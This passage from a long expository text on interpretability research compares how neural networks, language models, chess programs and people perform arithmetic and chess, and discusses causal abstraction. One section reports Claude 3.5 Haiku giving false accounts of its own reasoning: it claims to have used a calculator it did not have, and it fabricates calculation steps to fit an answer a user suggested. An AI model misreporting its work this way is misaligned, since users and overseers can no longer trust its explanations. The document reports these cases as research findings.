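Zhong and colleagues examined two networks in detail. In Model A they had fixed the attention so that it always gave both inputs the same weight, while Model B could learn its attention in the normal way. They identified Model A as Pizza and Model B as Clock. (One sentence of the paper swaps the labels, but all the measurements agree with this.)

In one experiment, the researchers used the networks' mistakes to tell their methods apart. When they removed all but one of Model A's circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong when the two numbers were certain distances apart, as the Pizza formula predicts. When they did the same to Model B, its accuracy did not depend on the distance. With three circles, Model A got 91.4% of the sums right and Model B got all of them.

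On each of Model A's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the model's scores for all possible answers, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The Clock formula explains that much because it differs from the Pizza formula by only one factor.

Two further measurements compare the networks. Gradient symmetricity measures how closely the effect of a tiny change in the first number's coordinates matches the effect of the same change in the second's. Pizza should score close to 100% because averaging treats the two numbers alike. Clock multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%. Distance irrelevance is close to 0 if the correct answer's score depends mainly on the distance between the two numbers, and close to 1 if the distance hardly matters. It was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model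 B.

The researchers trained many more networks at attention strengths between these extremes and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as attention increased. Some of the intermediate networks may combine the two, using Clock on some circles and Pizza on others. The design did not completely determine which algorithm a network learned, since after several tries the researchers also got Pizza from a very wide network with full attention.

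Networks use more than two algorithms even for this one task. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that passed the test arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was 6% to 12% among those with two to four layers. Others arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms those networks use for future work.

### The case for a single algorithm

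These results were evidence against the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar circuits. Researchers, many of them at McGill University, have since defended the hypothesis in two papers that share some authors.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks follow one general method, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us find a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Because 7 × 13 = 91 and the two divisors have no common factor greater than 1, each pair of remainders matches exactly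 one number from 0 to 90.

A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors except 1 to give exact clues, so the networks use approximate ones. On each circle, a neuron is active when the answer lies within a certain arc of neighbouring numbers. The numbers are ordered differently on each circle, so these sets of neighbours overlap in different ways, and the correct answer is the number consistent with all the circles.

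McCracken and colleagues tested this account on many networks with different designs and between one and four layers. In most settings, they could replace the neurons with the idealised waves their theory describes without reducing the network's accuracy. They also proved that the number of circles a network needs to separate the correct answer clearly from the rest grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern. With a modulus of 66, which does have factors, the networks tended to use circles that correspond to exact remainders. This is the strongest evidence for the comparison with the theorem, because the training data did not indicate the factors.

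They accept that Clock and Pizza may be very different circuits, but compare them to two implementations of breadth-first search, a method for exploring a graph by visiting all of a point's neighbours before going further. Two programmers can store the list of points to visit in different ways and produce quite different machine code, but both have written a breadth-first search.

This description is general, but it excludes some methods. A person working out 34 + 41 (mod 59) on paper would probably add the numbers to get 75, then subtract 59 to get 16. This method gives the right answer every time without using circles or overlapping sets, so at this level of description the networks share a mechanism with each other but not with that person.

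Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that Clock, as the 2023 paper described it, does not occur in practice. They examined a Pizza network and a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. For each circle, they took the neurons in the first layer after attention that responded to it, and plotted each of the 3,481 sums as a point according to the input those neurons received. If the Clock network had already added the angles, the points should have formed a circle, with sums that have the same answer in the same place. But both networks produced a filled disc, which is the result of averaging pairs of points on a circle. In each network, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation.

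A third type of network produced a different shape. It places the coordinates of the two numbers side by side instead of adding them, and its points formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues explain both shapes with one formula. They model the input to each neuron as

cos(wa + s) + cos(wb + t),

where s and t shift the two waves. If s and t are the same for every neuron, the neurons together form a disc, and if they vary independently, the neurons form a torus. The torus has four coordinates, two for each number. Adding the first to the third and the second to the fourth turns it into the disc, so the disc is a flattened version of the torus. On their view, all the networks turn a torus into a circle of answers, and some flatten it on the way.

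The researchers trained 703 networks of each type and found very similar distributions of shifts in those with fixed attention and those with normal attention. This is strong evidence that the two types represent the sums alike in the first layer. But when the researchers repeated the older measurements, the two types still differed in gradient symmetricity, a difference they rate as "very strong" in their own table. They also found some neurons with a Clock-like component in the networks with normal attention. Their conclusion that the two types are very close "under all metrics" is therefore too strong. Attention does make these networks compute somewhat differently, but the difference is more gradual than the contrast between Clock and Pizza suggested.

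Whether the networks share a mechanism depends on how finely we describe them:

| Level of detail | Pizza network | Clock network | Side-by-side network | Person with pencil and paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Adds modulo 59 | Adds modulo 59 | Adds modulo 59 | Adds modulo 59 |
| General method | Overlapping sets on several circles | Overlapping sets on several circles | Overlapping sets on several circles | Ordinary sum, then subtracts 59 if necessary |
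| Shape of first-layer activity | Disc | Disc | Torus | None to compare |
| Gradient symmetricity | High | Lower, but varies widely | Low | None to compare |

The parties disagree about one fact, whether the Clock network has already added the angles when the signal reaches its first layer of neurons, and the later evidence on this is better. Otherwise they mostly disagree about which row of the table to call the "algorithm", the same question that came up with the two-state and four-state machines for even and odd.

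All this evidence comes from small networks trained on a single task. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark have reported that language models also use trigonometry for ordinary addition, but we could not have inferred this from agreement among small networks alone.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Researchers disagree about how different the networks that learn modular addition are. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) presents another case, in which the difference between networks is visible to the naked eye.

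Their networks draw pictures. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every possible input. One network draws a nearly symmetrical skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked, without having to aim for any particular image. The researchers then gave a second network with the same layers random starting weights and used standard training to make it reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look the same.

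The two networks look very different when each neuron's activity is drawn as an image. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. The trained network contains irregular patterns that become symmetrical only in the final layer. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network encodes the same regularity several times in unconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. They call the orderly alternative a unified factored representation, and compare the two to messy and well-organised code.

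Because of this difference, changing a single weight in the bred network might open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while such changes in the trained network just distort the picture.

The trained network may be as orderly as the bred one but spread each feature over many neurons, so that no single neuron's picture shows it. Kumar and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking at combinations of neurons and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained skull still fell apart, and the bred one still changed in meaningful ways. These results make the objection less plausible, though they don't exclude every combination of neurons.

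The comparison doesn't show how common such disorder is in large models, because it covers only a few pictures and the trained network had only one picture to learn. For large models, the researchers rely on analogy and on examples of odd behaviour, such as their report that GPT-3's arithmetic depended on which objects it was adding up. They also say that such symptoms could disappear in newer models while the disorder remains. If so, a model that scores well and shows no symptoms is not evidence for or against their hypothesis.

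The skulls show that two systems can give the same output for every input and still respond differently when their weights change. Further training changes the weights, so two models with equal scores today may not stay equal after developers train them on something new. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the same point in causal terms, noting that two representations can be equivalent on everything we observe and still disagree when we intervene.

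### Fitting an algorithm to a network

Researchers also use interventions to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Their standard is causal abstraction. They write the algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and look for a mapping between these variables and the network's internal activity. For the mapping to hold, changing the activity that supposedly encodes a variable must change the network's output as changing that variable would change the algorithm's output.

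Suppose a network adds £47 and £38, and we think it carries digits as the first cashier does. That algorithm has a variable for the carried digit, which is 1 for this bill. We run the network on a second bill of £41 and £32, which has nothing to carry. From this second run, we copy the activity that we believe encodes the carried digit and paste it into the run on the first bill. If we are right, the total should drop from £85 to £75. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted output.

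This test is much stricter than comparing answers. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined whether only one algorithm can pass it, using networks so small that researchers could list the possible explanations. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check separately for "only the first is 1" and "only the second is 1".

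The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and 85 different parts of it could each compute XOR perfectly without the rest. On average, there were 535.8 ways to interpret a part's neurons as logical operations. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for each. Both algorithms passed the intervention test with a perfect score, and between them they fitted the network in 159 ways.

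These totals overstate the number of distinct algorithms, because they count the same algorithm again each time it fits a different set of neurons. XOR is also an extreme case, because its four possible inputs rule out few explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, with no clear further drop beyond four operations. But the typical number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one either. Nobody knows which trend prevails in large language models, which are far larger but also perform many more tasks.

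In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that any algorithm for a task will fit any network that performs it if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. The proof mainly assumes that every layer keeps different inputs distinguishable, that some pattern of activity in each layer can produce each possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. They argue that the conditions are reasonable for real networks.

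The idea behind the proof is that if a layer's activity still contains all the information about the input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the input, calculate what the algorithm would output after the swap, and choose whatever activity makes the network produce that output. The mapping then performs the computation that researchers credit to the network, much as the people who wrote the list for Block's conversation machine did the thinking credited to the machine.

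Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on a task in which a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and the model has to complete "Kristi gave it to". The algorithm they looked for has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with a flexible mapping, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly. An untrained model has random weights and can't complete the sentence, so it can't be carrying out an algorithm for doing so.

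### Which mappings should count

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple mappings. Most researchers use linear ones, which can rotate the network's activity to put each variable in its own set of coordinates but can't do much calculation themselves. In the Pythia experiment, the linear mapping came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and the fit improved roughly in step with the model's performance, as we would want in a good test. But Sutter and colleagues could not justify the restriction in general, and the linear mapping sometimes did better than the model, which suggests that even a linear mapping can learn part of the task.

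Restricting the mappings to linear ones is reasonable only if networks encode the relevant variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do. This supports starting with linear mappings. However, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the general hypothesis is too vague to test and that researchers have to check one feature at a time. They also have to check whether the network uses the feature, because information can be easy to read from a network's activity without affecting its output.

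Testing a mapping on new inputs is another safeguard. Sutter and colleagues' flexible mapping failed on names that were not in its training data, because it had memorised the examples rather than found something the model does with names in general. But a failure can also be misleading. In another task, even the flexible mapping did no better than chance for one algorithm, apparently because it was still not powerful enough to find the fit that the theorem guarantees.

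At the other extreme, a description can be too detailed to be useful for comparison. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation of a circuit as a causal abstraction of it, and notes that every circuit is then trivially an interpretation of itself. If we require that much detail, a network shares its mechanism only with exact copies, whereas if we accept any mapping, it shares one with every network that performs the task. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) works out which changes to a network's internal coordinates preserve a given abstraction, but it takes the choice of abstraction as given.

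If researchers report finding a human algorithm in a network, a good fit alone is weak evidence. They need to say which mappings they allowed and show that the same kind of mapping does not fit rival algorithms or an untrained network equally well. Their claim is more convincing if the algorithm also predicts something specific that its rivals do not, as the Pizza formula did when it predicted which sums Model A would get wrong with only one circle left.

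Even then, the researchers have looked inside only the network. They can copy the carried digit from one run of it to another, but they can't do the same with a cashier's thinking. They have to infer her algorithm from her behaviour, including her own account of what she did. That may be enough to tell carrying from rounding, but many more detailed descriptions would still fit the evidence.

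## How language models, chess programs and people reach the same skill

Children learn at school to add in columns from right to left and carry, as the first cashier did with the shop bill. Psychologists study how people add without paper mainly through response times, mistakes and what people report.

Adults who add in their heads get slower and make more mistakes as the numbers get larger. *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* describes how Groen and Parkman used this effect to infer how people add. In first graders, the time for a single-digit sum grew by about 410 milliseconds for each unit of the smaller number, as if the children started from the larger number and counted up. In adults it grew by only about 20 milliseconds, which seemed too fast for counting, so Groen and Parkman proposed that adults remember the answers.

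After age ten, most children report that they remember small sums and no longer count silently. Most psychologists accepted these reports, but Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, argue that adults may still count, only very fast and automatically. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* (2023) considers whether years of practice turn silent counting into a rapid mental scan.

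Adults also use other methods, such as the second cashier's rounding. In an experiment described in *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic*, people were more accurate when they counted or broke a sum into easier parts than when they relied on memory. Even carrying is less clear-cut in the head than on paper. *Categorical and continuous* reports that people find 24 + 37 easier than 17 + 39, though both require carrying a 1 and have similar totals. This seems to be because the units add up to only 11 in the first sum but 16 in the second.

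There is therefore no single human method to compare a language model with. A model's method could resemble the written method, recall from a memorised table, or one of the shortcuts adults use.

### Helices, heuristics and parallel paths

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three mid-sized language models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. In each model, the internal activity representing a number lay close to a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. Position along the line roughly corresponds to the number's size. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, so 36 and 46 are at the same point on the circle that repeats every 10 but at different points on the line.

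They propose that the models add using a version of the Clock algorithm, which rotates one number's position by the other's. To add 36 and 59, for example, start with their positions on the circle of ten, which are 6 and 9. Nine steps on from 6 is 5, the last digit of 95. The other circles and the line narrow the answer down to 95.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one sum, changed the first number, and then replaced the activity for the changed number with the helix's approximation of the original activity. If the helix captures the information GPT-J uses to add, the score for the original answer should recover. At the best layer, the helix restored about 86% as much of that score as the real activity did, using only nine coordinates per number. A helix with the numbers in random order had no such effect. This is good evidence that the helix matters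 for addition. The evidence for the Clock step is weaker, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the model turns two helices into one. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

A year earlier, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had described two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, differently. They examined individual neurons in these models and in Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics". In Llama3-8B, for example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range, including the correct answer, 158. Other neurons respond to an even first number or to a particular last digit. No single neuron finds the answer, but many of them raise the score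 of 158, so it ends up with the highest score.

The identified parts of Llama3-8B preserved 96% of its preference for the correct answer when the activity everywhere else was replaced with averages. Of the most important neurons, 91% could be assigned to a recognisable heuristic. Switching off all the neurons of one heuristic reduced accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of 95%. Much of the ability survived because the other heuristics still favoured the right answer. When the model made a mistake, it still had plenty of relevant heuristics, but their combined effect in favour of the correct answer was slightly weaker on average.

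Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and published the results in March 2025 in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. They trained a second network to imitate Haiku's internal activity using more interpretable units, called features, and traced how these features influence one another. They found two main kinds of path running in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and which favours answers ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

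The companion paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes tests of these paths in Haiku itself. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The last digit changed but the approximate size did not, as expected if the paths are separate. The new last digit, 8, is what 9 + 9 would give. But suppressing the feature for a second number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

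The feature for 6 + 9 also works outside ordinary sums. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The feature was active because the answer is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The experiments explain a few sums in detail, but they don't measure what percentage of Haiku's arithmetic the paths account for. The imitation network also reproduced Haiku's activity with an error of about 22%, so it may have missed other steps.

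### Do the three accounts conflict?

The three accounts largely describe the same process at different levels of detail. The helix is how a model represents numbers, the heuristics are what its neurons respond to, and Anthropic's paths show how groups of features work together on one sum. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 is what Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic, and it also picks out one position on Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle of ten. Anthropic's researchers found similar features and interpreted them as more and less precise versions of the calculation on the circles.

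In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that carry out much of the model's addition. The neurons form groups that respond to sums with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes its result onto the circle with the same period. Switching off these neurons cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%.

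Feucht and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first adds 8 and 6 to get 14, using the same neurons as for ordinary sums, and only later converts 14 to February. When they copied the activity from the question about August into an unrelated sum, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. The model does represent the months in a circle, but they found no such circle for the answer in the layer where the two inputs are combined. A researcher who had found only the circle of months would have wrongly inferred that the model moves six places around it.

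Some disagreement remains. A few features in Haiku, such as one for numbers beginning with 9, don't correspond to a position on any circle. Nikankin and colleagues also contrast their heuristics with a "genuine" algorithm, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark consider the model's method an algorithm. This disagreement is partly about terminology, because a set of simple rules applied in parallel is also a procedure. The practical question is whether the rules keep working on sums unlike those the researchers examined.

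*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) provides some evidence that language models use the same mechanisms for arithmetic when the wording changes. In three Llama-3 models, many of the same neurons were important whether a problem appeared in symbols, in Python code or as a story. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt to the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. The models had the means to calculate the answer but didn't always activate it correctly. Millière and Rathkopf warn against mistaking this kind of failure for a lack of competence.

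The experiments so far mostly used numbers short enough for the models to read as a single unit, or token. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B on sums of three ten-digit numbers. This model reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, from left to right, so it has to anticipate each carry before it has written the digits that produce it.

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. Wen and colleagues combine these sums into a "carry potential" for the hundreds column of 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is the whole part, 1. They found that the model's activity varies smoothly with this potential and that the model behaves as if it rounded down a slightly noisy estimate. A small error makes no difference at 1.51, but at 1.02 it can turn a carry of 1 into 0. Most mistakes were off by one and occurred when the potential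 was near a whole number. Pushing the activity toward a larger carry changed the output from 4 to 5, and a smaller push was enough when the estimate was already near the threshold.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) explains similar failures differently, arguing that language models predict a carry by looking only one digit ahead. In 347 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so whether they produce a carry depends on the units, which are two digits away from the hundreds. The carry potential for the hundreds is 1.02, so Wen and colleagues' account also predicts trouble with this kind of sum. The two accounts describe different mechanisms but predict many of the same mistakes, so the mistakes alone won't always show which is right.

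Carrying is a matter of degree in Qwen3-4B, as it seems to be in people, but the two differ in which carries are harder. People find 17 + 39 harder than 24 + 37. The carry potentials of these sums are 1.6 and 1.1, and under Wen and colleagues' formula the model is more likely to get 24 + 37 wrong. Wen and colleagues tested much longer sums, and a model would rarely get either of these wrong, but the example shows how people and models can both be sensitive to the size of a carry without sharing a mechanism.

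### Which models have these mechanisms?

The models that researchers have examined most closely are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The evidence on more recent models is mostly about how they represent numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in Llama-4, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, as well as in much simpler systems. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the training text shows these periods, probably because people often write round numbers.

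The periodic pattern is weak evidence that a model can calculate. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger pattern at a period of ten. But a simple classifier could identify a number's last digit with high accuracy from the transformer's representation, and did no better than chance with the LSTM's.

Even a model whose activity makes the last digit of a sum easy to read may fail to add longer numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) compares two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. A classifier could read the last digit from the first version's activity in 12.7% of cases and from the second's in 84.8%, but the second version's accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers. As *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges, researchers don't yet have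 a unified account of how language models do arithmetic.

### A model's account of its own method

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 36 + 59, Anthropic's researchers asked how it got the result. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer 95 in this conversation too and found the same features as before. Their explanation in the Transformer Circuits Thread is that Haiku learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe the school method, while its own method of adding developed during training without anyone describing it. The tracing could have missed a carrying step, but the interventions make it unlikely that Haiku simply did what it described.

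A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, and the written steps may then be part of the computation. Anthropic's researchers compared three examples. When Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, tracing showed that it computed the square root of 64, as it had written. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. In the third example, a user suggested a final answer to a problem involving the same cosine. Haiku worked backwards from the suggestion to an intermediate value that would lead to it, and presented this value as the result of a calculation. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the written reasoning changed to match.

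These examples show that a model's explanation can be accurate, invented or constructed to fit an answer, and that all three can look alike. They don't show how often each occurs. An evaluator who reads a correct description of carrying has evidence that the model can describe the method, but needs other evidence that the model used it.

People can also be wrong about how they calculate. If Thevenot and Barrouillet are right, many adults who say they remember that 3 + 2 is 5 are counting without noticing. So when a person's explanation and a model's both describe carrying the 1, the match is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. A psychologist can at least check the person's explanation against their response times, or against their working if they used the written method.

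### Four ways to choose a chess move

In chess, players can reach a high level by methods that differ even more. In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. *Deep Blue* (2002), a paper by Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the computer, describes how it chose moves. For each move it could make, it considered the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on. It scored the positions at the end of these sequences with a formula its designers had built from chess knowledge, and chose the move that led to the best result if both sides played well. With special chips, it could examine up to about 200 million positions per second.

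In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. Grandmasters considered only a few moves and did not look much further ahead than strong players below their level, but they were better at noticing which moves deserved attention. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage disappeared, though later studies found that strong players keep a small one. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces.

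Grandmasters and Deep Blue both look ahead. But Deep Blue's strength depended on an enormous search, whereas grandmasters rely on recognition to keep their search small.

A transformer can play chess well without a search program. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one with 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million games. Stockfish, a strong chess program that does search, had estimated the chance of winning after each possible move, and the transformer learned to predict these estimates. To play, it predicts the value of every legal move and picks the highest. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level there, but only 2299 against other programs. These ratings are not directly comparable with each other or with Kasparov's tournament rating, because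 they come from different groups of opponents.

Some of the transformer's weaknesses would be very odd in a grandmaster. It receives only the current position, so it can't detect whether that position has already occurred twice, and a third occurrence allows a draw. In completely winning positions, where a grandmaster would normally form a plan and carry it out, the transformer may give several moves a win probability of almost 100% and switch between them without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues had to use Stockfish to help it choose in such cases.

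A chess network that plays without a search program may still have learned to look ahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Erik Jenner and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the network from Leela Chess Zero, a program that normally combines its network with a search. The researchers switched the search off and chose puzzles in which the best first move depends on what happens later. Changing the network's activity on the square of a future move often harmed its choice of first move much more than changing the activity on other squares. A simple classifier could also use the network's activity to predict the player's next move after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy.

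This is strong evidence that Leela's network represents future moves and uses them in these puzzles. It doesn't show that the network compares many lines of play as Deep Blue did, or that it looks ahead in every position. We also can't assume that the DeepMind transformer does the same, since Jenner and colleagues examined a different network with different training.

The overlap with human thinking includes concepts as well as looking ahead. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Thomas McGrath and colleagues, in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), looked in its network for concepts that people use, such as material balance and king safety. They could predict many of these from the network's activity, and the predictions improved during training. This shows that the network contains the information, but not that it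 uses each concept as a human player would. AlphaZero and people could also have arrived at the same concepts simply because the concepts are useful in chess.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn chess concepts from AlphaZero. They searched its network for concepts that were uncommon in human games but that another network could learn from examples. They gave four leading grandmasters puzzles based on these concepts, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and tested them on new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones. Four players are too few to estimate the usual benefit, but the result suggests that people can learn some of what AlphaZero discovered by itself. However, the grandmasters learned from its moves, not its internal activity, and each may have found a different reason for playing them.

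## The argument that hard tasks force similar solutions

AlphaZero may share concepts with human players because chess is so demanding that any strong player, human or machine, develops them. If the same is true of hard tasks in general, passing a hard enough test would be evidence that a system shares a mechanism with humans.

### Why harder tasks might have fewer solutions

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins call this idea the contravariance principle. The harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and the more likely any two of them are to be similar in the ways that matter for the task.

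A network that only has to tell a circle from a square, always drawn at the same size and in the same place, could detect corners, measure the area or check a single pixel near one corner of the square. None of these methods would let it sort photographs taken from any angle and in any lighting into 1,000 categories. Two networks that can sort photographs therefore seem more likely to work in similar ways than two that can only tell circles from squares. Similarly, fins evolved separately in several lineages of swimming animals.

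Part of the principle is true by definition. Suppose we call task A harder than task B when every system that solves A also solves B. Then A can't have more solutions than B, but its solutions need not be more alike. If B has a hundred solutions of two very different types, A may rule out ninety-eight and leave one of each type. Seeing is a hard problem, yet evolution has produced both camera-like eyes and compound eyes.

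Some evidence suggests that harder tasks do narrow the range of solutions. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) cites experiments by Ann Huang and colleagues on recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time. Networks with different random starting points developed more similar internal dynamics when the task was harder, although their weights differed more.

### From similar layers to matching units

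Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version of the principle for artificial networks. They distinguish two ways a layer of network A can resemble a layer of network B.

The layers are weakly aligned if an affine map turns the activity of one into the activity of the other without losing information. An affine map multiplies each value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. In symbols,

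z_B = T z_A + a,

where z_A and z_B list the values arriving at the units of each layer, T is a fixed table of weights, and a is a fixed list of constants. The equation has to hold for every input in the task.

The layers are strongly aligned if each unit in A has its own counterpart in B that responds in the same way, except perhaps for scale.

Weak alignment is easier to achieve. Suppose the two units of a layer in A receive the values x and y, while those in B receive x + y and x − y. We can calculate either pair from the other, so the layers are weakly aligned, but no unit in A matches a unit in B.

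The difference matters once the units pass their values on, because a standard unit passes on 0 in place of a negative value. If x is 1 and y is −2, A's units pass on 1 and 0, while B's pass on 0 and 3. If y is −5, A's units still pass on 1 and 0, but B's pass on 0 and 6. Because B's output changes between the two inputs while A's stays the same, no affine map can turn A's output into B's. If the networks use these units, their next layers can't be weakly aligned.

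Conversely, the first theorem shows that if two networks, A and B, are weakly aligned in two adjacent layers, every unit that A uses in the earlier layer must have a match in B. A network uses a unit that blocks negative values if the task's inputs push the unit both above and below zero and the next layer receives its signal.

A hard task forces a network to use many units. Yamins and Nayebi write m(ε) for the smallest number of units that a network of the given design must use in a layer to do the task with an error of at most ε. This is their measure of difficulty. If A's layer has d units, then

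aligned fraction ≥ m(ε)/d.

If the layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 80 of them, at least 80% of A's units have a match in B. For an easier task that needs only 10 units, the guaranteed fraction is 10%. The guarantee also shrinks if the layer is much larger than the task requires. In a layer of 1,000 units, it is only 8% for the harder task. The true fraction may be higher, because A may use more units than it needs, and those will match too.

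Real networks are never perfectly aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version, whose guarantee weakens as the mismatch between the layers grows.

### How alignment can spread through a network

The first theorem assumes that two layers are already alike. The second, which Yamins and Nayebi call the zippering theorem, assumes this only for the last layer they compare. If that layer is weakly aligned and the networks are minimal, the layer before it must be strongly aligned. Strong alignment includes weak alignment, so the same argument applies to each earlier layer in turn. The idea is that if the networks differed early on in units that the task needs, later layers would amplify the difference until it showed in the output.

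"Minimal" means roughly that no layer contains redundant units. The theorem also allows for rare exceptions, such as networks with extra layers that cancel each other out. A network with randomly chosen weights would have zero probability of being an exception, but training doesn't choose weights at random. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether training favours the exceptions, though they see no reason why it should.

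Imran Thobani and colleagues had seen a pattern like this in practice. They trained several copies of an image-recognition network from different random starting points. At each layer, the copies were nearly weakly aligned before the units blocked negative values and much less so afterwards, but they were close again at the next layer.

For transformers, Yamins and Nayebi find that units should match inside each layer's attention and inside the small network that follows it, but that only weak alignment spreads in the main channel that carries information between layers.

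### What a test result would have to show

If two networks met the conditions and their outputs agreed, corresponding units would play corresponding roles in every layer. The networks would then be very close to sharing an algorithm. However, as with the smallest automaton for a task, this conclusion depends on minimality, and a test score establishes neither minimality nor agreement at the output.

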